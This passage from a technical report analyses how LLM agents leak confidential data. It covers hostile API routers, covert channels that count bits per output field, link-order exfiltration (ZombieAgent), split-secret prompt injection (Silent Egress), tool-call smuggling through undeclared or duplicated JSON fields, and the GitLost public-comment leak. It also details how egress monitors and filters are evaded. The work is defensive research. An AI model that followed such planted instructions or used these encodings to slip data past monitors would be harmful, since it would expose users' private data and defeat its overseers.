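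Internal connections need limits too. OpenAI says the models passed through other parts of its research network before they reached the internet. Restricting the proxy to its package registries, as GitLab advises, would therefore probably not have been enough on its own. The plan of action in OpenAI's later technical report begins with network and access protections across the company's research systems.

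None of this is available for a service on somebody else's machines, which includes most email services and nearly all commercial routers.

### Checking for altered tool calls

Some defences address the router's ability to rewrite responses. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocks commands which download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Blake Crosley reports that it stopped every attack in one artificial test and blocked 1% of harmless commands, but that an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time. Fu and colleagues tried a similar allowlist, which stopped only 31% to 44% of the calls they inserted. Many of their attacks edited files or added faulty code, leaving no domain or package name to check.

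Fu and colleagues also had a second model review each call over a direct connection that bypassed the router. The reviewing models blocked 39% to 64% of the inserted calls, depending on the model and how well the attacker had disguised the call. They also blocked harmless calls, which made up about half of everything one of the models blocked.

Liu and colleagues would prefer model providers to sign their responses, so that an agent's software could detect any change. They found no major provider that did this. Signatures would solve the problem of rewritten calls, but they would not keep prompts confidential, because the router reads each prompt before the provider receives it.

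### Routers in sealed hardware

AEGIS, a router designed by Xie and colleagues, is meant to forward prompts without letting its operator read them. It relies on an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The enclave can produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the program the enclave is running by a hash of that program, called a measurement.

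AEGIS works as follows.

1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that will handle prompts and records its measurement in a public log.
2. The client reviews the code, builds the program from it and checks that the result has the published measurement. It then saves that measurement.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the client's side sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation that contains this number, its measurement and a fingerprint of the certificate for the encrypted connection.
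4. The client's program compares these with what it expects. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
5. Otherwise it sends the prompt through the encrypted connection, which ends inside the enclave. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged to the model provider and returns the response unchanged.

The operator's ordinary software still checks who the customer is, chooses a provider account and handles billing. It can choose a provider from a list but can't supply an address, because the permitted addresses are part of the measured program. It gets back information such as token counts and timing. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old attestation, and the certificate fingerprint stops it from passing off a connection to a different program as one to the enclave.

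AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request, 3.7 from forwarding it and 2.0 from the enclave. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one. A call to a model takes around a second, so few users would notice, though an agent that sends images or long documents would lose more time.

AEGIS does not hide the size and timing of messages. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can work out the length of each token in a streamed response and use those lengths to reconstruct some of the text. The router's operator is especially well placed to do this because it handles every connection and can practise on its own traffic. If the support agent's model drafts an email about a refund, the operator might be able to recover part of it. Padding every message to a standard size would help, but the researchers left that for future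 work. They also excluded physical attacks on the hardware, which have broken other enclaves.

AEGIS stops the router's operator from reading the customer's record, but the model provider still receives it.

Attestation also proves only which code is running, not that the code is benign. If postmark-mcp had run in an enclave, version 1.0.16 would have produced a valid attestation even though it copied every email to its developer. But its measurement would have changed, so a client that had saved the measurement of version 1.0.15 would have sent nothing until somebody approved the new one. In effect, this extends version pinning to software that runs on another company's machine.

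Someone therefore has to read the code, so Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles prompts to 851 lines, short enough for a customer to read. They also planted ten faults in a test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten, Codex found eight, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. These results are encouraging, but a hostile operator would hide a fault more carefully than a researcher preparing a test.

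Changes to billing or account management don't affect the measurement, so only updates to the small core need a new review. Customers who don't want to do that review can accept any version signed with a key they already trust, but they then depend on the operator's intentions again, and on the operator keeping the key safe. LiteLLM's maintainers, for example, lost control of their publishing credentials through a security scanner.

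## How much information an output schema lets through

An internet provider that can't rule out a compromised ticket vendor can still limit what the vendor receives. Under premise 4 of the containment argument, the output schema sets this limit. If the schema permits few values, little secret information can get through, and the provider can calculate how much could.

### Counting the possible outputs

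The capacity of an output schema, the most information one output can carry, is log₂ *N* bits, where *N* is the number of outputs an observer can tell apart. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) gives this formula for any noiseless channel, one whose output always arrives as sent. If the ticket vendor adds a fifth status, `closed`, to its original four, one status update can carry log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, instead of 2.

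The count depends on who sees the output. If the contractors' screen shows `resolved` and `closed` in the same way, the contractors can distinguish only four statuses. The vendor's staff can read the raw request, including its field order and arrival time, so they can distinguish far more than five different requests. A company worried about a compromised vendor has to count every variation the vendor can observe.

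Capacity is also a maximum, so an output can leak less than its schema allows. The support agent normally uses the status to report what has happened to the refund, which the contractors are allowed to know. The status leaks the fraud review only if the review affects which status the agent chooses. A schema check can't detect this because it checks only a value's form, not why the agent chose it. `escalated` is valid whether the agent chose it because the refund was late or because the account is under review.

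Costa and colleagues add a ranking of types to the labels in FIDES. A Boolean (a yes-or-no value) ranks below an enumeration (a fixed list of permitted values), and an enumeration ranks below a string, which they treat as unbounded. When FIDES queries its second model about hidden data, it restricts that model's output to text that fits the requested type, so a Boolean answer can't contain an instruction or an account number.

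FIDES's ranking of types doesn't add up the bits released over several answers. To combine two types, FIDES takes the lowest type that ranks at least as high as both, so two Booleans combine to a Boolean. Fifty-four yes-or-no answers would therefore get the same type as one, although 54 are enough to convey a 16-digit account number. An operator whose policy accepts Booleans from confidential data would also need to limit how many it accepts.

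Metere applies the counting formula to a mediator that permits a fixed set of actions and refuses everything else. With ten permitted actions and refusal as an eleventh outcome, each call carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. But this limit covers only the agent's choice of action, not the action's contents. Sending an email counts as one action, even if the body contains a customer's whole record.

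### What one output tells a guesser

Min-entropy leakage expresses the same limit as a change in somebody's chance of guessing a secret in one try. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) gives the two probabilities it needs. Before seeing any output, an observer does best to guess the most likely secret, which succeeds with probability

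*V* = max *p*(*x*)

where the maximum is over all possible secrets *x*. After seeing an output *y*, the observer guesses whichever secret is now most likely. Averaged over the possible outputs, the chance of success is

*V*′ = Σ max *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*)

where the sum is over outputs and the maximum is again over secrets. The min-entropy leakage is log₂(*V*′ / *V*). No conditional probability *p*(*y* | *x*) can exceed 1, so each term in the sum is at most *V*. There are *N* terms, so *V*′ is at most *N* times *V*.

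Seeing one of *N* possible outputs multiplies an observer's chance of guessing a secret correctly by at most *N*. If a customer has a random four-digit PIN, an observer has one chance in 10,000 of guessing it. One status field with five possible values can improve that to one in 2,000 at best. Six such fields have 15,625 possible combinations, which is enough to reveal the PIN with certainty.

Mestel (2019) proves in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that for deterministic systems, whose outputs involve no randomness, the capacity is exactly the logarithm of the number of outputs the observer could see. The limit also holds for secrets that the agent never read but that relate to what it did read. If late payments suggest that a customer has lost their job, a status with five possible values that depends on the payment history can't make a correct guess about the job more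 than five times as likely.

The average number of bits leaked can understate the risk. Mestel repeats an example from Geoffrey Smith in which a system reveals a whole secret one time in eight and nothing the rest of the time. If a ticket comment leaked a random 16-digit account number (about 53.2 bits) this way, the average leak would be only 6.6 bits. But an observer's chance of guessing the number would rise from one in ten quadrillion to about one in eight, which is a min-entropy leakage of roughly 50 bits.

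Min-entropy leakage can also be misleading when the secret is a yes-or-no fact. Suppose 2% of customers are under fraud review. Someone who guesses that a given customer is not under review will be right 98% of the time. A status that reveals the truth raises this to 100%, which is a leakage of only 0.03 bits, yet it exposes every customer under review. The measure works well for long random secrets such as account numbers and passwords. For a sensitive yes-or-no fact, the company should assume that any output that depends on the fact could reveal it.

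### From a status to an account number

A random 16-digit account number has 10¹⁶ possible values, so it contains log₂ 10¹⁶, or about 53.2, bits of information. The table shows how many ticket updates an agent would need to send one account number if it used each field as efficiently as possible.

| Field in the ticket update | Capacity in bits | Updates needed for one account number |
|---|---|---|
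| Yes or no | 1 | 54 |
| One of four statuses | 2 | 27 |
| One of five statuses | 2.32 | 23 |
| A 64-bit reference number | 64 | 1 |
| A comment of 200 printable ASCII characters | 1,314 | 1 |

The comment figure assumes that each character is one of 95 printable characters and so carries log₂ 95, or about 6.57, bits. One comment can hold 12 account numbers written out in full, or 24 in a compact code.

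A real identifier often takes fewer bits to send than a random number of the same length. In a 16-digit payment card number, the last digit is a checksum calculated from the others, and the first six usually identify the bank. An observer who can work out those six from the bank is missing only nine digits, or 29.9 bits, which 13 five-value statuses can carry.

The reference field's capacity is the easiest to underestimate, because the field looks as structured as the status. A developer might include it so that the vendor can match a ticket to an invoice, but any whole number in the range would pass the schema check. The mediator could also check that the number belongs to one of this customer's invoices. If the customer has eight, that cuts the capacity from 64 bits to 3. Better still, ordinary code could fill in the invoice number instead of the model.

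The company could similarly shrink the comment field to 4.32 bits by replacing free text with a choice of 20 prepared comments, but contractors would lose any explanation not on that list.

### Number, order and timing

These figures cover only the contents of the fields. The agent can also vary the number, order and timing of its updates, and the vendor can observe all three.

The order of the fields in a message usually has no meaning, so a sender can choose it freely. *N* items can appear in *N*! different orders, so their order can carry log₂(*N*!) bits. That is one bit for two fields and 9.5 bits for six, about four times as much as the status carries. The order of whole messages can carry information in the same way. If the agent has ten tickets to update, the ten statuses can carry 23.2 bits and the order of the updates another 21.8.

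The timing of an update can also carry more information than its status. An agent that may send one update at any minute of an eight-hour day has 480 possible times to choose from, which can convey 8.9 bits. If the vendor records the time to the second, the choice can convey 14.8 bits. If the agent may either send an update or stay silent in every minute, it can convey one bit a minute, or 480 bits a day.

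Mestel's main theorem is that in a deterministic system with a finite number of internal states, the amount that can leak over *n* steps grows either in proportion to *n* or only with its logarithm, and an efficient algorithm can determine which. In one example, a user of a shared resource can choose only when to start and stop using it. There are about *n*²/2 ways to do this, so the leak is about 2 log₂ *n* bits. Over 480 minutes the leak is 17 bits, and doubling the time adds only two more. Mestel regards logarithmic growth as broadly safe, though not in every situation.

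The ticket system could leak less if a ticket's status could only stay the same or move forward, from `open` through `waiting`, `escalated` and `resolved` to `closed`. Suppose the agent reports the status of one ticket every day for 30 days. If it can choose any of the five statuses each day, the reports can carry 69.7 bits, which is more than an account number. Under the forward-only rule, there are 46,376 possible histories, or 15.5 bits. The rule would be inconvenient because an escalated ticket could never go back to waiting. The company would also have to limit the number of tickets per customer, because each new ticket starts a new history.

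### A set of links as an alphabet

Small choices add up in real attacks. After an earlier attack, ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as given, with nothing added, on the assumption that an unaltered link can't carry a user's data.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that this assumption was false. The attacker supplied one link for each letter, each digit and the space, and planted text made ChatGPT open them in an order that spelled out private data. None of the links contained anything private, because the choice of links conveyed the information. With 37 links, each request could carry about 5.2 bits. Requests don't always arrive in order, so the researcher also prepared links that indicated a character's position.

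Radware reported the problem to OpenAI on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. The findings became public on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a stricter rule. The agent may automatically open a link only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so its index is unlikely to contain an address that someone created to hold a user's data. For any other link, the agent has to look for a different site or show the user a warning.

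The rule stops private data from appearing in an address, but the agent can still choose between public addresses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that a larger blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the problem. An attacker with more pages needs fewer requests. With 4,096 pages, each visit could carry 12 bits, so five visits would be enough for an account number.

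Embrace The Red suggests storing each page for a few minutes after the first visit, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would help, but with 36 pages and no repeats, the order of the visits can still carry about 139 bits, which is more than two account numbers. If the site's owner can see which pages the agent opened but not their order, the limit falls to 36 bits. Opening a copy that the crawler had saved would avoid contacting the site, though the copy might be out of date.

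Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and also any link on a page it had already fetched (Willison, 2026). Ayush Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer by getting Claude to spell them out one letter at a time as it followed links on a site. Anthropic removed the permission to open any link on a fetched page, so Claude can't follow a useful link unless the address also comes from the user or a search.

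### A secret in four pieces

An attacker can also split a secret into pieces that look harmless on their own. *Silent Egress* tested this in February 2026 with a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, which held a made-up secret while it summarised a web page. Text planted in one of four parts of the page told the agent to send the secret, either in one request or in four fragments. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

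The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs and in none of 120 further runs with harmless pages. The attack worked in 99% of runs that called for a single request and 77% of runs that called for fragments, apparently because the small model had trouble with the longer instructions. A more capable model might follow them more reliably, but the researchers tested only this one.

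Splitting the secret across requests reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data from 96.7% to 26.3%. The exact figures are doubtful, however, because the paper reports a lower rate, 15.8%, for the first three requests together. Under its own definition, that rate can't be lower than the rate for the first request alone. The paper also defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the fragments arrived, but gives no results for it, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker would recover a whole secret.

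The researchers tested defences only against the unsplit attack. One defence was a filter that blocks values whose characters vary enough to look random. No data left while this filter was on, but the agent didn't try to send any in those runs, so the result is weak evidence that the filter works. The filter ignores values of ten characters or fewer, so it would not block the four-character fragments in the paper's example.

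The filter would also miss an account number sent in one piece. It blocks values that score above 4 bits per character, and a string of digits can't score above log₂ 10, or about 3.32, however random it is. The filter is designed for software keys, which mix letters and digits.

To catch secrets split across requests, *Silent Egress* recommends comparing the requests within a session, limiting how many the agent can send, and tracking where the data came from. The advantage of tracking is that even the shortest fragment keeps the label of the whole secret.

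### A budget for each destination

A mediator can also limit the total number of bits that leave, even if it can't tell which of them carry a secret. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (May 2026) describes an egress monitor that does this and also rewrites the messages. The paper's author works for Enclawed, whose product includes the monitor.

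The monitor first normalises the text by removing invisible characters, replacing lookalike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones, and putting the fields of structured data in a fixed order. Readers notice no difference, but this stops an attacker from hiding data in the choice of characters or the order of fields. Optional stages also standardise spacing, punctuation and the choice between synonyms.

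The monitor also estimates how many hidden bits each message could carry and subtracts them from an allowance for the message's destination. For example, it subtracts up to six bits for each character of base64, a common way of writing arbitrary data as text. The allowance refills at a set rate. When it runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination.

With one ledger per destination, the ticket system's allowance is hard to set. If the support agent sends 2,000 status updates a day and the company counts each at its full 2.32 bits, the allowance has to be about 4,640 bits a day to cover normal work, which is enough for 87 account numbers. The company could instead keep a separate ledger for each customer. Three updates about one customer can carry only 7 bits in total, so the contractors would learn very little about any one account. This works only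 if the agent never has two customers' records in the same session, since it could otherwise use one customer's updates to send another's data. The company would also need to count emails and ticket updates against the same ledger, in case one attacker can read both.

It is harder to decide how many bits to count for free text. A 200-character comment can carry 1,314 bits, and counting all of them would use up any reasonable allowance at once. Counting fewer means assuming something about how an attacker would encode the data. The paper describes its estimates as deliberately too high, but the scanner looks for signs such as random-looking or incompressible text. Research cited in the paper has produced hidden messages that are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary writing, and a scanner of this kind might count very few bits for those.

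### What a measured zero means

The paper measures what gets past the monitor by attacking it. For each way of hiding data, a program hides random bits in an ordinary message, the monitor processes the message, and a second program tries to recover the bits. If *X* is a hidden bit and *Y* the recovered one, the surviving capacity is their mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

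This value is 1 if the second program always recovers the bit and 0 if the program's answer is unrelated to the bit. The paper also corrects for a bias that makes leakage estimates from small samples too high.

Under the default settings, the monitor blocked all data hidden in invisible characters, lookalike letters and field order. Data hidden in spaces, punctuation, synonyms or base64 got through in full, although the monitor flagged every attempt. With enforcement on at every stage, no data got through any of the text or timing channels in the results, but the monitor then rewrites wording, slows messages down and may block a legitimate attachment.

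The monitor can limit some channels without closing them. An agent that sends a series of images can hide data in how bright each one is, and making them all equally bright would ruin them. The monitor rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, so brightness can carry at most 3 bits per image.

Each zero comes from only 20 trials, but most of the stages apply fixed rules, so a method that fails 20 times will probably keep failing. A more serious limitation is that each test uses only one program to recover the data. As Metere notes in the paper on agent skills, processing a message can never increase the information in it. The recovered bits are therefore a minimum for what got through, and a better decoder might have found more. Counting a schema's possible outputs gives a maximum. If a field has only five possible values and the observer can see nothing else, no encoding can get more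 than 2.32 bits out of it.

Several encodings remain untested. The paper lists message size as a possible carrier but gives no result for it. The rule-based stage for wording handles only the kinds of choice its rules cover. An optional stage, which the paper did not measure, has a language model rephrase the whole message, and this should also remove signals in clause order or formality. Even perfect rephrasing would preserve the meaning, so an agent could still send a signal by blaming a delay on the bank for customers under review and on a public holiday for everyone else.

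The monitor also inspects only the text of messages. The paper says that structured blocks and message metadata need separate checks, so the results for text may not apply to a ticket's status field.

The paper found that rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at a steady pace closed it. The second result assumes that the agent sends messages quickly enough to fill every slot. If it skipped some slots, the gaps between messages would still vary in length, and each gap could carry information.

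The paper acknowledges that one bit always leaks, because an agent can choose whether to send a message. For a random account number, one bit hardly matters, since it only doubles an observer's tiny chance of guessing correctly. But one bit can reveal whether an account is under fraud review, and the agent can leak another bit each time it chooses whether to send a message.

The monitor has an optional stage that sends filler messages, which can hide whether the agent had anything to send. This could be fairly simple for tickets, since ordinary code could send every ticket's current status once an hour, whether or not it had changed. A missing update would then no longer convey anything, though the status could still carry its 2.32 bits. This wouldn't work for emails, because customers wouldn't tolerate hourly messages with no news.

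## Why schema checks miss extra fields and free text

A status field with five possible values limits a ticket update to 2.32 bits only if the agent can't add anything else to the update and every program that handles it reads the same status. Schema checks often don't guarantee either condition.

Three defects can let confidential data past a schema check. The schema may allow undeclared fields. A declared field may be broader than its purpose requires, like the free-text comment on a ticket. The mediator and the tool server may also parse the same message differently, so that the mediator approves one call and the server runs another. Each defect needs its own fix, because a free-text comment can still carry confidential data after undeclared fields are rejected, and removing the comment doesn't help if the server acts on a value the mediator never read.

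### Fields that nobody declared

Tools usually declare their arguments in JSON Schema, a standard for describing data written in the JSON text format. The ticket tool's schema might look like this:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "ticket": {"type": "integer"},
   "status": {"enum": ["open", "waiting", "escalated", "resolved", "closed"]}},
 "required": ["ticket", "status"]}
```

The following update satisfies it:

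```json
{"ticket": 4127, "status": "waiting", "colour": "blue"}
```

JSON Schema checks only the fields a schema names and by default accepts any others, whatever they contain, so an undeclared `colour` field passes. To reject undeclared fields, a developer has to add `"additionalProperties": false` to the schema for the outer object and for every object nested inside it. The permissive default lets a service add a field without breaking older software, but it is a bad default for a confidentiality check.

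*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) surveyed the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers in November 2026. Most of these were the most-used servers in one public registry. Every schema accepted undeclared fields at the top level.

An extra field does little harm if the receiving software ignores it, and the official MCP SDKs in the study drop such fields before the tool runs. But some gateways forward every field when they translate between providers' formats, and the operator of a hostile tool server can read everything the server receives.

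The study shows how such an operator could get the model to supply the data. The researchers republished a file-reading tool under its usual name with one extra required field. They also planted a note telling the agent to fill that field with the name of the user's workstation. The mediator used the original tool's schema, which allows undeclared fields, so it approved the calls and logged only the file path. The workstation name reached the server in 29 of 30 trials across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

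In those trials, the user's request told the model to follow the note exactly. With more neutral requests, the name still leaked in 23 of 30 trials. Without the note, the name did not leak in any of 25 trials, although the models nearly always filled the field with something harmless. In a later test that added a field to each of ten tools from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the user's email address leaked in 133 of 150 attempts.

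A workstation name and an email address are only mildly sensitive, and models might be less likely to disclose a payment history. The researchers also wrote the mediator's policy themselves, and it looked up the approved schema by the tool's name alone. A mediator that compared the server's current schema with the approved one would have detected the new field.

The simplest repair is to close the approved schema by setting `additionalProperties` to `false`. When the researchers did this and replayed 207 calls that carried the extra field, the mediator refused all of them. The company has to close its own copy of the schema, because the attacker writes the one on the server.

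### Two readings of the same call

Several programs parse a tool call on its way from the model to the tool, and they may interpret it differently. Under the JSON standard, the names in an object "SHOULD be unique", but they don't have to be. If a name appears twice, JavaScript keeps the last value, while some other parsers keep the first or reject the message. Unlike many other decoders, Go's standard JSON decoder ignores capitalization in field names.

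Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave identical inputs to 17 configurations (twelve parsers and five schema validators). Of the 55 possible pairs of deployed parsers, 43 disagreed about the value of a repeated or disguised field in at least one of 22 test inputs. The researchers designed those inputs to cause problems, and ordinary control inputs caused no disagreement.

Even without an attacker, 558 of the 4,693 distinct real-world schemas in the survey led to different arguments or verdicts depending on which component handled the call. For 17 of these, validators gave different results on whether the schema itself was valid. The rest differed because only some components filled in default values. Suppose the ticket tool has an optional `notify` field that defaults to all followers of the ticket. If the agent leaves it out, the mediator has no recipients to check, but the ticket system then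 notifies every follower, including an outside one.

Tool-call smuggling deliberately exploits such disagreements to get a call past a mediator. In one demonstration on an airline task, the mediator approved and logged the cancellation of the user's own reservation, while the tool cancelled another customer's. Both programs followed their documented behaviour. The attacker needed the ability to rewrite the call in transit, while the other results require attackers with different capabilities.

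| Result | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|
| 558 of 4,693 schemas gave different arguments or verdicts | Nothing |
| The mediator approved one cancellation and the tool made another | A gateway or router that can rewrite the call before the mediator reads it |
| A Python mediator and a Go tool read different values in 82 of 84 replayed calls | Text the agent reads, when a tool accepts JSON inside a string |
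| The user's workstation name reached the server in 29 of 30 trials | The tool server and a note the agent reads |

The attack is hardest for someone who controls only text the agent reads. The researchers saw none of the ten models in the study write a repeated or disguised field name into the call itself, though they could not fully check this because some providers return only a parsed call. But some tools take a whole JSON document as the value of one argument, and the models usually copied the attacker's version of such a document intact. In the survey, 24 tools on six servers accepted such arguments.

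A hostile LLM API router can already read every prompt, so it hardly needs smuggling to steal a customer's record. Smuggling would be more useful to an attacker who can alter calls but not read prompts. That attacker could get the mediator to approve an email to the customer while the email server sends it to someone else. The company's log would show the customer's address, so a later review would find nothing wrong.

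### Parsing each call once

The study's repair removes the second reading. It works as follows.

1. One program parses the original message, including any argument that the company has marked as containing JSON.
2. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema, at every level, and fills in the defaults.
3. The mediator checks the resulting call.
4. The tool runs that same call. If the call has to cross a network, the mediator writes it out in a standard form that has only one reading. It adds a cryptographic seal over the call and its ID, which the tool's software verifies before parsing.

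Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested this repair and several weaker defences with 7,412 crafted inputs. With one pairing of mediator and tool and no defence, 361 of the inputs produced the attacker's action. Schema validation reduced this only to 352, because nearly all of the 361 inputs were valid. Parsing once in the mediator but forwarding the original text stopped none of them, because the tool parsed that text again. The full repair stopped all 7,412 inputs across all the pairings they tested and blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls.

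Most of the 7,412 inputs would have failed anyway on that pairing, so the total makes the result look stronger than it is. The tests that left out parts of the repair are more informative. For example, 48 inputs got through to one Go library when the program didn't drop undeclared fields.

The repair also removed the extra field from calls to the impersonating server. That server's own schema required the field, so it rejected the calls, and the attack failed visibly. A legitimate tool that added a required field would also reject calls until somebody approved its new schema.

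The seal works only if whoever runs the tool checks it. A ticket vendor may have no interest in doing so, and then the company can still send each call in the standard form but can't detect a change made after the call leaves its network. The company also has to read the tools' descriptions to find out which arguments contain JSON, since none of the surveyed schemas marks them. The repair doesn't check types, so a separate check has to confirm that a ticket number is a number.

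### Rules that get lost in prose

Parsing a call once doesn't change the text in an approved comment field, so the contractors receive exactly what the model wrote. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, part of the documentation for a product that runs AI agents on code repositories, includes a schema with the same problem for labels that an agent may attach to an issue. The schema refuses undeclared fields and limits `confidence` to `HIGH`, `MEDIUM` or `LOW`, but its `rationale` field accepts any text. A maintainer would probably want the rationale, even though it could contain a secret.

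A company could keep such a field and tell the model what not to write in it. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this for summaries that one agent writes for another, using 36 invented scenarios with no attacker. The summaries tended to keep a fact but lose the rule that restricts it. With a 25-word limit, GPT-5-mini's score for preserving such rules fell from 0.95 to 0.69, where 1 means that every rule survived word for word. Its score for preserving useful facts stayed above 0.99. In the refund case, "under fraud review, billing staff only" might become "under fraud review", and the next agent would have no reason to withhold it.

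Vague rules helped little even when they survived. With no rule, GPT-5-mini revealed the protected fact in 44 of 48 trials. Adding "use discretion" reduced that to 35, and plainly stating that the fact was confidential reduced it to 2.

Wang and colleagues then compared three remedies.

| Remedy | GPT-5-mini leaks | DeepSeek-R1-32B leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking the agents to preserve the rules | 58 of 288 | 42 of 288 |
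| Removing the exact forbidden phrases | 0 of 288 | 0 of 288 |
| A correct list of permitted readers attached to each fact | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The zero leak counts for phrase removal are based only on exact matches and known aliases. Some outputs still paraphrased the secret or revealed what kind of secret it was. Two outside annotators checked 130 outputs and agreed that 10 contained a leak. They disagreed about another 27, so the true number could be much higher.

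With correct lists of permitted readers, both models completed every task without leaking. A third model, Qwen3-32B, leaked in 4 of 48 trials despite correct lists, which suggests that the protection still depended on the model following them. Ordinary code could instead apply the lists before the model starts writing, by removing facts the recipient isn't allowed to see.

### Who writes the labels

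Wang and colleagues took the correct lists from their own annotations of the scenarios. A company would have to get them from somewhere else, and mistakes in them lead to more leaks. When 5% of the labels were wrong, the two models leaked in 2 and 3 of 48 trials. When 30% were wrong, they leaked in 11 and 15 and completed fewer tasks. When the researchers reversed the labels, the leaks rose to 44 and 38, about as many as with no rule.

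The agents are unlikely to add missing labels themselves. Of 40 summaries written without any prompt about privacy, only three added a restriction on the protected fact.

The database can supply labels for much of the customer record. The company decides once that billing staff may read the fraud-review column and contractors may not, and code attaches that label whenever it fetches the column. Free-text notes are harder to label because one note can mix a preferred time for phone calls with a suspicion of fraud. Treating every unlabelled note as internal is safe, but it would also keep the phone times from a contractor who needs them. Wang and colleagues describe automatic labelling as an open problem and suggest that a pipeline send nothing when confidence in a label is low.

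Minimum-Necessary Communication (*MNC*; Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the application's developer specify a finite set of candidate messages for each step instead of labelling every fact. The developer also writes a contract that states the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, how long the message remains valid, where it may go next and whether an agent may store it in memory. The system discards candidates that break the contract or don't give the recipient enough information to do its job, then releases the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk. For example, a scheduling agent that knows about a medical appointment might release only a free time slot. If no candidate qualifies, the agent can pass the private work to a trusted program, ask the user or send nothing.

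The contract stays attached after the message arrives. A message derived from the original may contain only fields the original was allowed to contain, and the list of further destinations and the lifetime can only stay the same or shrink. So if the company's monitor also controls the contractors' system, that system can't pass a status to a chat service unless the original contract allows it.

Xu and colleagues tested Minimum-Necessary Communication with three small open models on 600 runs per policy. When agents shared everything, the best of five attackers guessed the private information 32.6 percentage points more often from the internal messages than from the public result alone. Minimum-Necessary Communication cut this gap to 3.5 points and raised task success from 37% to 57%. Restricting the agents to brief receipts, without contracts, gave the same 3.5 points, so most of the initial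 protection came from the short messages.

With identical text, a method that only rewrote messages permitted 99.9% of forbidden uses, such as forwarding or storing the message, because rewriting a message can't stop anybody from forwarding it. The contracts permitted 0.4%. An ordinary monitor without the new method permitted 0.8%, so the contracts improved only slightly on existing practice in that test.

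The method did worse when the task needed private evidence. On 400 such cases, success fell from 87% with full sharing to 68%, though the share of cases with a forbidden disclosure also fell, from 58% to 4%. Passing the difficult cases to a trusted program raised success to 80%, but this requires a program the company trusts with the private data.

### Comments that go public by default

A text field is riskier when its contents are public. GitHub's agents can't write to a repository directly. They request an action, such as posting a comment, and a separate job with the necessary permissions checks the request and carries it out. If a developer doesn't list any permitted actions, GitHub lets the agent request the creation of a single issue by default. The body of an issue can hold 65,000 characters, enough for about 4,000 account numbers, and anyone can read it if the repository is public.

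GitHub designed the system on the assumption that agents will misuse legitimate channels. *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the system keeps credentials away from the agent and holds the agent's requests until the agent has finished. The system then filters the requested actions, moderates the text and removes secrets. *Threat Detection* describes a further job that checks for planted instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code. GitHub acknowledges in its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) that disguised or unfamiliar credentials may get past detection, and that an agent may write plausible but inappropriate text within its limits. Private source code could also get through, because it needn't contain a credential or look like an attack.

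In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack of this kind. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that answered public issues with comments and could also read the organisation's private repositories. Planted text in an issue made the agent put private content in its public reply. The agent was permitted to comment, and its reply was a valid comment.

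A developer can deny private access to any workflow that replies in public, and software can enforce that without understanding the text. The researchers' view that no code change can fix the flaw, reported in The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, therefore seems too pessimistic. GitHub's October specification has a default rule against moving private data to public places, but developers can switch it off unless they use strict mode. The rule applies to "private workflows", so it may not cover a workflow that starts from a public issue, as the one in GitLost did.

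Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported in July 2026 that Elad Meged of Novee Security had found a similar problem in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meged tested the vendors' own repositories with their default settings. Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets because it approved a command that appeared safe, then posted the command's output on a public thread by default. Each decision was reasonable separately. But approving a command because it only reads data and can't change anything on the machine ignores who will read the output.

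Anthropic fixed each reported flaw, and Meged kept finding new ones. By the last round, secrets were getting out without a write, a log entry or a connection to an attacker's server. SC Media reports that one later flaw let an attacker hide data in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Google's and OpenAI's products failed in different ways, as Google's didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had set, and OpenAI's let one stage of a workflow leave files that the next stage trusted.

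Meged recommends repeating the safety check wherever a later stage uses an agent's output. For a public thread, the check would have to confirm that everyone is allowed to read the text, not just that the agent was allowed to produce it. The support company could likewise check that the contractors are allowed to read a ticket comment before it goes to them.

### When the task is to write prose

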